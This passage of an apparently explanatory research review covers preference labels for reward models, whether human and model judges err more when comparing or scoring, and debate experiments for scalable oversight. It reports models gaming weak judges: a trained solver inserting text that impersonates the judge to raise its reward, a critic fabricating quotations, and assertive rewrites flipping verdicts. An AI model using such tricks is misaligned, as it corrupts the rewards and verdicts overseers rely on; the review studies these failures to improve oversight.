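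The methods in the last two rows choose their questions more carefully, using a binary search through each voter's ranking. The search finds the lowest-ranked option worth at least a given fraction of the favourite, such as half. With 100 options this takes about seven questions. The method then assigns that option's value to it and every option ranked above it, so it never overstates a value. Repeating the search with smaller fractions gives a rough outline of all the voter's values. The method adds up each option's estimates across voters and picks the option with the highest total.

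Voters can answer yes-or-no questions instead of supplying numbers. Amanatidis and colleagues show that about (log m)² questions of the form "is this option at least d times as good as that one?" also achieve a constant distortion, if each voter's values add up to 1. The question contains the number, as in the coin-toss method for measuring a probability.

For questions about values, the same rates of growth hold even if the answers are inaccurate, as long as every answer is within a constant factor of the truth. This is encouraging for overseers, who may know that a medical correction matters far more than better wording without knowing whether it matters 50 or 100 times as much.

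Zhao and colleagues propose adding a small amount of such information to preference data, for example by having labelers flag especially poor answers. But the number of questions in the theorem is per voter, so if prompts are the voters, labelers would have to answer some questions about each prompt, or the reward model would have to infer the importance of new prompts from similar ones.

### Training on prices

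To get a common unit across prompts, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay for the better of two answers. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. One labeler gave a price of 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures. Replacing an adequate answer about the nuclear family with a more formal and informative one was worth 0.13.

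Whitfill and Slocum compared two ways of using these judgements. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model. Their cardinal version trains the model until the size of this increase matches the price.

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Each method used the judgements on the three prompts to weight the models, and it succeeded if it gave more weight to the preferred one. The cardinal method succeeded in 90.3 percent of 401 cases and the ordinal method in 83.3 percent.

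The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The cardinal method was right in 91.7 percent of these and the ordinal method in 33.3 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because both methods counted as right when the labeler was indifferent, which must have happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, the cardinal method was right 32 times and the ordinal method 4 times.

This is direct evidence that prices for single answers can predict preferences between models. But Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the advantage may be smaller in a new sample. With only three prompts, comparisons alone were usually enough.

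The second experiment used simulated labels from a reward model, which scored the answers in each pair. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on either the difference between the scores (the cardinal method) or only its sign (the ordinal method). The cardinal method achieved a 50 percent higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the ordinal method after 14,000. Most of its advantage was on pairs with medium or large differences. These conditions were ideal for the cardinal method, since the reward model that supplied the training differences also graded the results.

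In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained the same kind of model on the labelers' real judgements. Most of the results are for held-out pairs, where they checked whether the model favoured the answer the labeler preferred. The last row gives win rates against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

| Measure | Ordinal | Cardinal |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
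| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal method did better on important pairs and worse on matters of style, as one would expect of a method that gives more weight to important improvements, but it didn't get more pairs right overall. On Arena-Hard, its model won about 55 percent more often than the ordinal method's model, but both lost more than nine times out of ten.

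Most of these percentages are also close to chance, and they vary widely with a setting that controls how far the model may move from the original. At a lower value, the cardinal method favoured the preferred answer in 65 percent of all pairs and the ordinal method in 50 percent. At a higher value, the figure was only 34 percent for both. The cardinal method did better on the price-weighted measure at all three values of the setting.

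Prices didn't make the model noticeably more truthful. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the cardinal method scored 33.7 percent and the ordinal method 33.3. The differences on two tests of knowledge and reasoning were just as small. This fits the purpose of the prices, which is to measure how much an improvement matters to the labeler, not whether an answer is true.

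Only five people provided the labels, and on a small set of shared pairs they agreed about 67 percent of the time. They also never had to pay the prices they gave, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and real payments usually don't differ much. A labeler who doubled every price would do no harm, because Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's prices by their spread. But it would matter if labelers exaggerated some kinds of improvement more than others, such as those that sound responsible.

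### Ratings, margins and comparisons of gaps

Other researchers have tested cardinal training with ratings instead of prices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) added comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings, to train reward models on both kinds of judgement about the same answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that neither kind was clearly better for models with about 70 billion parameters. That study repeated the comparison across many language models and found that training on ratings worked much better, though the gap was much smaller for the stronger models.

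Wang and colleagues got their best results by combining the two. Their combined model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, and ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024. The later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also gives stronger preferences more weight in training.

These results favour including some information about preference strength, but that information can be ordinal. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that show which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for answer A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the method trains the model to put a wider gap between A and B than it currently puts between C and D. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't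 apply to these labels.

Chittepu and colleagues built the labels from a dataset in which language models had scored every answer. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on four kinds of information about the same pairs. They used a larger reward model to measure how often each model's answers beat those of the model trained on plain comparisons. They also measured length-adjusted win rates on a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0.

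| Training information | Wins against plain comparisons | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparisons | – | 11.7% |
| Comparisons with the same margin for every pair | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Comparisons with numerical margins | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Order of the margins | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The order of the margins worked at least as well as the numerical margins, although the difference in the middle column is within the uncertainty. On a smaller set of 5,000 pairs, where GPT-4.1-mini judged directly which preferences were stronger, the order of the margins won 62.2 percent of the time and the numerical margins won 56.9 percent.

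The advantage didn't extend to every task. With GPT-4.1-mini's labels, a method that weighted each pair by its numerical margin was slightly better at predicting which of two answers had the higher score (64.0 percent versus 63.0). With the original labels, selecting the pairs differently raised this accuracy from about 71 to 80 percent but produced worse answers. Chittepu and colleagues think this version gave too much weight to weak preferences, which are often noise. The numerical margins came from language models and may also have been noisy, so the experiment doesn't show that order would work better than accurate numbers.

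Developers can sometimes infer the strength of a preference without asking labelers for it. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method that can use the time a labeler took to choose, on the assumption that quick choices reflect strong preferences. Because some people read faster and some texts take longer, it compares times only within groups of judgements by the same labeler on texts of similar length. The method therefore needs only the order of strengths within each group.

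A strong stated preference also doesn't by itself show that the gap between two answers is large. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test of whether strong preferences from some labelers predict the choice of a held-out labeler. Even if they do, the labels don't show whether the gap is large or whether it is moderate and people judge that prompt with little noise.

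Weak preferences may not be stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of cases. Choices originally marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better".

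## How people and models perform when they compare and when they score

People usually make fewer errors when they compare items than when they score them. So even if an overseer's comparisons change from one day to the next, scores may not be a better record of what the overseer thinks. Researchers can test this by giving the same items to similar raters in both formats and counting the errors. The results for language models as judges conflict, partly because the experiments count different things as errors.

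### Seven tasks for crowd workers

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In every experiment, they randomly assigned each of 100 people to one of two versions of a task. People either gave a number for each item or chose which of two items had the larger number.

The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons. If someone guessed that the person in one photograph was 34 and the person in the next was 41, the researchers counted this as judging the second person older. Equal guesses counted as half an error. Five tasks had known answers. The other two, rating advertising taglines and how well images matched a search term, were matters of taste. For those two, "error" is how often people's answers disagreed.

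| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
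| Relevance of images (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task. The difference was largest for distances between cities, where people's numerical estimates ordered the pairs barely better than chance.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by first giving each a number, which would explain this result. Someone can picture a map and see that one pair of cities is further apart than another, yet have little idea of either distance in kilometres. Under the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, nothing calculated from a set of data can carry more information about the world than the data themselves. If people did derive their comparisons from scores, the comparisons therefore couldn't be more informative than the scores.

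The extra errors must come from each person's guesses being off by different amounts on different questions. Guesses that are consistently too high or too low can't explain them, because the researchers compared only numbers that came from the same person. Someone who guesses everyone's age five years too high still puts the photographs in the right order.

The times don't show how long a single judgement takes, because they cover a whole task and each comparison involves two items. Each comparison also carries less information than a score out of 100 could, so fewer errors per judgement don't guarantee better final estimates, as the error bounds described earlier imply. In the spelling task, people still got 40 percent of the pairs wrong when comparing.

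### Why a single item is hard to score

Psychologists had found a similar weakness with much simpler items. George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* reviewed experiments on absolute judgement, in which people place one item at a time on a scale. In one experiment, listeners learned a number for each of several tones. They almost never confused two or three tones, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones there were, the listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly. Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch hardly helped, so the mistakes weren't due to neighbouring tones sounding too alike.

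A 100-point scale could carry 6.6 bits, but if the same limit applied to a person marking answers out of 100, the marks would carry no more information than six grades.

The limit may not apply to written answers, though, because it concerns items that differ in only one respect. Miller also described an experiment in which listeners could distinguish about 150 combinations when tones varied in six ways at once, including loudness and duration. Two answers to a medical question differ in many more than six ways. Later experiments found that some people can raise their limit with long practice.

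Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, proposed that people in these experiments have no lasting scale in their heads. On their account, a listener judges the difference between the current tone and the previous one, then adds it to the previous tone's correct number, which the experimenter has just announced. This would explain why the previous item affects people's answers. If they are right, scoring is itself a kind of comparison, made against a remembered item.

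Other psychologists objected that a purely relative account fails when the items are unevenly spaced, because the same gap in number then corresponds to gaps of different sizes in pitch. The theory also relies on feedback that most overseers never get, since nobody tells a labeler the correct score for one answer before showing the next.

### Marking essays and choosing the best and worst

Some schools and examiners have replaced marks with comparative judgement, in which teachers see two essays at a time and choose the better one. Software then fits a score to each essay, usually with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement*, analysed 49 such assessments. They estimated that each essay needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90, where 1 would mean that the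 scores contain no random error. Each comparison involves two essays, so 100 essays need 500 to 700 comparisons in total for 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

Some of the highest published reliabilities come from adaptive systems, which use the results so far to pair essays of similar quality. Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, used simulations to show that this pairing can inflate the reliability figure. If an essay wins early comparisons by luck, the system then pairs it mostly with strong essays, and may never pair it with the weaker ones that would reveal the mistake.

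A more basic criticism of every version is that high reliability shows only that another group of teachers would probably produce much the same order. The teachers might agree because they all recognise good argument, or because they all like neat prose. The order also doesn't show which essays deserve a pass, so examiners have to add some essays whose grades they already know.

Best–worst scaling gets several comparisons from each question. The rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst, which settles five of the six possible pairs, all but the middle two. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people judge how positive or negative words and phrases were with both this method and a rating scale. With the same number of judgements, best–worst scaling gave more reproducible results, which again means that people agreed with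 one another more closely.

### Confident answers that break the instructions

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges can ignore features of an answer that are irrelevant to what they are judging. They found that comparing answers can do more harm than scoring them.

The first dataset has 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a computer can check. One prompt asks for a summary of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with certain keywords and some bullet points. The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. They had to consider only whether a response followed the instructions. For comparisons, each judge saw the two responses in both orders and could declare a tie. For scores, it rated one response at a time from 1 to 7.

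In some pairs, both responses followed every instruction and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges declared a tie in 2 to 7 percent of comparisons. When they scored the same responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 percent of pairs.

To check that the judges weren't simply giving every response the same score, the researchers also made responses that broke one, two or three of the instructions, then rewrote them in a more assertive tone. Before the rewriting, the two large judges could identify the better response by either comparing or scoring, especially when the other response broke several instructions. Afterwards, their comparisons became much less accurate when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of their scores hardly changed.

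The second dataset, MT-Bench, consists of open-ended questions without checkable answers. Tripathi and colleagues first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer in one of three styles without changing any facts or correcting any mistakes, and asked the judge again.

| Style of the rewritten answer | Preference flipped when comparing | Preference flipped when scoring |
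|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Long-winded and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering and agreeable | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were no more consistent than smaller ones. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters changed its preference in 38 percent of comparisons on average, compared with 33 percent for the model with 3 billion.

A flip isn't necessarily an error, because the judge's first choice may have been wrong, and on an open-ended question a reader could reasonably prefer a clearer or more polite answer. The three styles are also very different but had almost the same effect, so some flips may have come from the rewriting itself, which can change the result of a close comparison whatever the style. The formatting test is better evidence that comparisons mislead, because a program had determined which response was better.

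Developers of a weak model could exploit the effect. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores. However, all four judge models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of 2026. They also answered without reasoning first. The researchers left out GPT models, partly because those models tend strongly to pick the answer in one position in a pair.

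### More consistent comparisons, but the first answer has an advantage

A much larger study, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), supports comparing over scoring. Anand collected 350,000 judgements to test how finely model judges can distinguish between the systems they assess. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) on a scale from 0 to 5.

Asking more questions removes some kinds of error but not others. Suppose one judge always gives a certain system half a point more than other judges do. Further questions only measure that judge's taste more precisely. The reliability of a single judge therefore can't exceed

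V / (V + W),

where V is the variance that comes from real differences between systems and W is the variance that comes from judges disagreeing about particular systems. If V and W are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 however many questions there are.

Anand estimated a ceiling of 0.60 across all nine judges and 0.798 across the six current ones for questions from MT-Bench. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared answers from 12 systems with those from one fixed model, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. The judges hardly disagreed about which systems were better, and the ceiling was higher, at 0.986.

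The advantage of comparisons is less general than it looks. The estimate for comparisons rests on only 11 systems, because Anand dropped one whose data were incomplete. On three other sets of questions, the six current judges reached ceilings of 0.83, 0.92 and 0.93 with scores alone. Better instructions also helped. When Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own 1-to-10 template, which includes reference answers for some questions, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

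The order of the answers can also bias a comparison, a problem that scoring one answer at a time avoids. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The effect differed between systems, reaching 25 points for one of them, so it didn't cancel out. For comparison, the median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7 points. An evaluator can correct for this bias by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

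In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored 450 model responses to coding tasks by hand and had several kinds of automatic judge assess them. The best judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.81 for translating code between programming languages and 0.69 for writing code from a description. When asked to compare two responses instead, even judges based on large models often changed their verdict after the responses swapped places. A correlation and a rate of changed verdicts are different measures, so the study doesn't show how much better scoring was.

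Caching, or reusing saved responses, can make a judge look more consistent than it is. At first, 99.8 percent of Anand's repeated requests returned a saved response, so the judges seemed to agree with themselves perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tests newer judges such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, turns off caching for this reason.

### Judges that contradict themselves

The same judge may score answer A above answer B and then prefer B when it sees them together. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using scores from 1 to 5. The scores and comparisons conflicted for 23 percent of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and 28 percent with GPT-4o.

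Many of these conflicts are milder than an outright reversal. If two answers deserve 4.4 and 3.6, a judge limited to whole numbers may give both a 4 and still correctly prefer the first, which the study counts as a conflict. The study also records a tie whenever a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, and that tie conflicts with any difference in their scores. Coarse scores explain some of the conflicts, but not most of them. When the judge used a 100-point scale and the researchers averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, conflicts fell to 15 percent for Llama and 23 percent for GPT-4o.

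Comparisons can also contradict one another. Llama's comparisons contained a cycle or an inconsistent tie in 7 percent of sets of four answers, and GPT-4o's did in 12 percent. In sets of five, the figures were 15 and 24 percent, since a larger set offers more chances for a contradiction. Most of the contradictions involved ties, where the judge found A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C.

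Suppose a careful judge compares answers A, B and C, which have qualities of 5, 4 and 3, and notices only differences of at least 2. It will call A and B tied, and B and C tied, but A better than C. Giving each answer one score can't reproduce these verdicts if tied answers must have equal scores, even though the judge's only mistake is missing small differences.

Removing contradictions doesn't remove most errors. When Wang and colleagues combined each judge's probabilities for the two orders, the share of inconsistent sets of four fell to 2 percent for Llama and 3 percent for GPT-4o. But agreement with human-checked labels rose only from 80.4 to 81.6 percent for Llama, and from 78.7 to 81.5 percent for GPT-4o.

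When a model ranks more than two answers, the order it gives two of them can depend on the others. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to rank three answers, A, B and a third. Replacing the third answer reversed the order of A and B in 7 to 17 percent of cases, depending on the model and the third answer's position. A judge who compared A and B reliably would order them the same way in both lists.

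Several groups have proposed ways to measure or reduce contradictions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) distinguishes between verdicts that change when a pair is reversed and contradictions across a whole set of verdicts. It measures contradictions across a set by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent order, which is one for a simple cycle of three. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, reword each prompt in several ways, discard the versions that produce too many cycles, and fit a ranking to the rest. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge trained with a reward for making its scores and comparisons agree.

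*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking. Judges are inconsistent mainly on close pairs, and putting two nearly equal models in the wrong order does little harm. This is less reassuring when the overseer wants to know what is true, because a comparison the judge finds close may be the one that matters most, as in the earlier example of the two doses.

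### The same ranking with lower scores

A judge can also agree with people about the order of items but disagree about their scores. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested 23 models on 631 speeches about topics such as whether to ban anonymous posts. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and the models rated the speeches in the same way.

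The larger models often ranked the speeches much as people did. For five of the best model judges, average scores for each source of speeches correlated with people's averages at 0.85 to 0.92. But the stronger models generally gave lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. An overseer who accepted speeches scoring above 3 would accept a typical GPT-2 speech using the human scores but reject it using the model's.

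Which judge seems best depends on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B matched individual people's scores better than the larger Llama-3.1-70B did, because its use of the scale was closer to theirs, but the larger model reproduced the ranking better.

Sternlicht and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' scores differ from the human ones. The first is that strong models may be more decisive and so exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches. The second is that averaging fifteen people smooths out individual extremes, while each model judges alone. The second reason could explain why the human scores are less spread out, but not why they are higher, because averaging the scores for each speech leaves the overall mean unchanged.

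The study shows that a judge's scores can rank speeches well even when their overall level differs from every other judge's. It doesn't directly compare scoring with choosing between two speeches, because the researchers derived the rankings from the models' scores. It also doesn't test whether the speeches were true, and a good speech for banning anonymous posts doesn't establish that anyone should ban them. The judges read only one side of each topic, without the reply an opponent would give in a debate.

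### Random errors, shared errors and truth

These experiments measured success against different standards, which explains some of their disagreement.

| Experiment | Standard | Format that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, five tasks | known answers | comparing |
| Shah and colleagues, taglines and images | other people's answers | comparing, by a little |
| Tripathi and colleagues, formatting | a computer's check | scoring, if the worse response was assertive |
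| Tripathi and colleagues, open questions | the judge's own first choice | scoring |
| Anand | other judges' verdicts | comparing |

The experiments in the first and third rows both had correct answers, but people did better when comparing and models did better when scoring. The experiments also differed in their materials. Tripathi and colleagues designed the worse responses to be appealing, whereas nobody had altered the smaller circles to make them look large. None of these studies showed the same assertive but faulty responses to both people and models in both formats, which a fair test would require. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people also tend to favour assertive answers, so comparing might mislead human raters too.

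A plausible explanation is that seeing two items together draws attention to their most visible difference. With two circles, that is their size, which is what the question asks about. With two responses that both look competent, it may be their tone. A judge who sees only one response can't compare its tone with another's, and may pay more attention to the instructions. If this explanation is right, comparing helps both people and models when the most visible difference is the relevant one.

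Combining the judgements of several similar raters reduces random errors but does little about errors the raters share. If eleven people each have a 70 percent chance of picking the right item, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92 percent of the time. That gain disappears if all eleven fall for the same confident tone. Shah and colleagues' crowd workers may have made mostly random errors, which more comparisons would reduce.

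Shared errors can make judges look more reliable. If all four judges in Anand's smaller experiment had favoured assertive answers, their reliability would have been high because they would have agreed about which systems were best. Anand's finding that judges agree more when they compare is therefore compatible with Tripathi and colleagues' finding that style sways comparisons more easily.

Agreement among raters is a reasonable standard for tasks of taste, but it isn't enough for factual questions. If most people prefer one tagline to another, there may be nothing more to learn about which is better, at least for a company that wants to please most people. But Rome is slightly further north than New York, and if most raters believe the opposite, they will agree on the wrong answer whichever city is named first.

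The experiments with known answers avoid this problem only because their answers were easy to check. A researcher can measure a circle, and a short program can count paragraphs. Overseers most need help with questions that are harder to check, such as whether a long proof is sound or a large program is safe. A format that reduces errors on circles or paragraph counts may not reduce them on those questions.

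## What judges get right in debate experiments

In debate experiments, judges answer questions that they would often get wrong alone, and researchers check the verdicts against known answers. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. Judges choose between two answers in some experiments and accept or reject a single answer in others, and they may also state their confidence.

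### Choosing between two answers

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science fiction stories. Each question had two answers, one of which the question's writers had marked as correct. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The study compared these debates with consultancies, in which the judge heard from only one person, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges picked the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, too close to show a difference.

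Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between language models also beat consultancy, whether the judges were people or models. Their judges couldn't see the source text either. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The gains on those tasks were smaller and less consistent. Some of debate's advantage in the earlier experiments may therefore come from debaters finding evidence that the judge can't see. That wouldn't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow it.

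In all these experiments, one of the two answers is right by design. A judge who catches one debater lying can therefore choose the other answer without any evidence for it. Something like this may have happened in Michael and colleagues' consultancies with GPT-4. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's clumsy lies were a strong clue that it was defending the wrong answer.

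That inference fails if both answers can be wrong. Suppose both are wrong on half of all questions, and a judge picks the right answer 84 percent of the time when there is one. A judge who always has to choose will then pick a right answer on only 42 percent of all questions. Experiments that always include a right answer can't show how a judge would handle questions without one. Rankings have the same problem because they lack a zero point.

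A forced choice also doesn't show whether a judge is too gullible or too suspicious. A judge who picks the wrong answer accepts a false answer and rejects a true one at the same time, so both kinds of judge can have the same accuracy.

After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the answer marked correct was in fact correct. The debaters called it arguable 10 percent of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3 percent. Judges were supposed to pick the marked answer, so on a faulty question they had to guess what its writer had in mind. Subjective questions, such as those in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), have no marked answer, so there is no way to calculate a judge's accuracy on them.

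### When the advisers settle it between themselves

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the two advisers can change their minds. Each adviser is a language model that starts with its own answer to a difficult multiple-choice question. In each turn, it looks for the premise or step on which the two disagree, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final answer.

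The experiment used only questions on which exactly one adviser was right at the start. Without help, the judges answered about 20 percent correctly. They answered 49.2 percent correctly after a standard debate, 57.0 percent after reading two independent arguments and 62.1 percent after disagreement resolution.

The judges contributed little to that last figure. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, whether it was right or wrong, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on theirs. One adviser in each pair was clearly stronger, and a judge who always took that adviser's answer would have averaged 64.6 percent.

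Disagreement resolution still did much better than debate, where judges were right about as often as if they had picked an adviser at random. But the experiment left out questions on which both advisers were wrong from the start. A judge as trusting as GPT-4o-mini would probably have accepted those errors too.

### Accepting or rejecting one answer

Outside experiments, a person using an AI system often gets one answer and must decide whether to accept it. Zhang and colleagues point out that consultancy has the same structure. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic, which may agree or disagree, helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solution. In the consultancy version, the stronger model argued for its own solution without a critic. The researchers did not assign anyone an answer to defend, and the judge saw the whole problem.

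The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. If 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is right 70 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41 percent.

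The experiments covered five pairings of debater and judge. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge had itself worked through the solution when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
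| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The other two pairings showed no effect.

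In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. This matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. Both conditions held in the first three pairings. Neither held in the other two, where the critic had no clear advantage and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken. The researchers can't say which condition matters more, and they warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

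When debate helped, the judges' macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. They mostly relied on the critic to spot errors, so they would probably do little better than the critic on harder problems. The critic's first statement accounted for the whole gain. Adding the rebuttals left the verdict unchanged 94 to 99 percent of the time.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

A judge may perform well in a single test and still fail during training, when a model has thousands of chances to find what the judge wrongly accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a fixed model weaker than the one in training. It gave eight separate yes-or-no verdicts on each solution, not a grade, and the reward was the share that favoured the solution, so six out of eight gave 0.75.

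Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such text. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution and was rewarded with the share of verdicts the solver didn't win. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when an automatic checker supplied the rewards. The peak was only slightly higher with a critic, but accuracy didn't decline afterward as it did without one. This matters because developers who lack known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

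The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by allowing it almost no reasoning, the critic made up quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy with the weakened judge, but not with the normal one. Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing may therefore not hold for weaker judges or for training.

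### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Unlike two rival answers, a claim and its denial can't both be wrong, so one of the judge's options is always right without the researchers having to arrange it.

The researchers recruited 34 people whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. Each person gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds and answered again. The consultant argued for the wrong side about half the time. People completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

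| Judges' prior views | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

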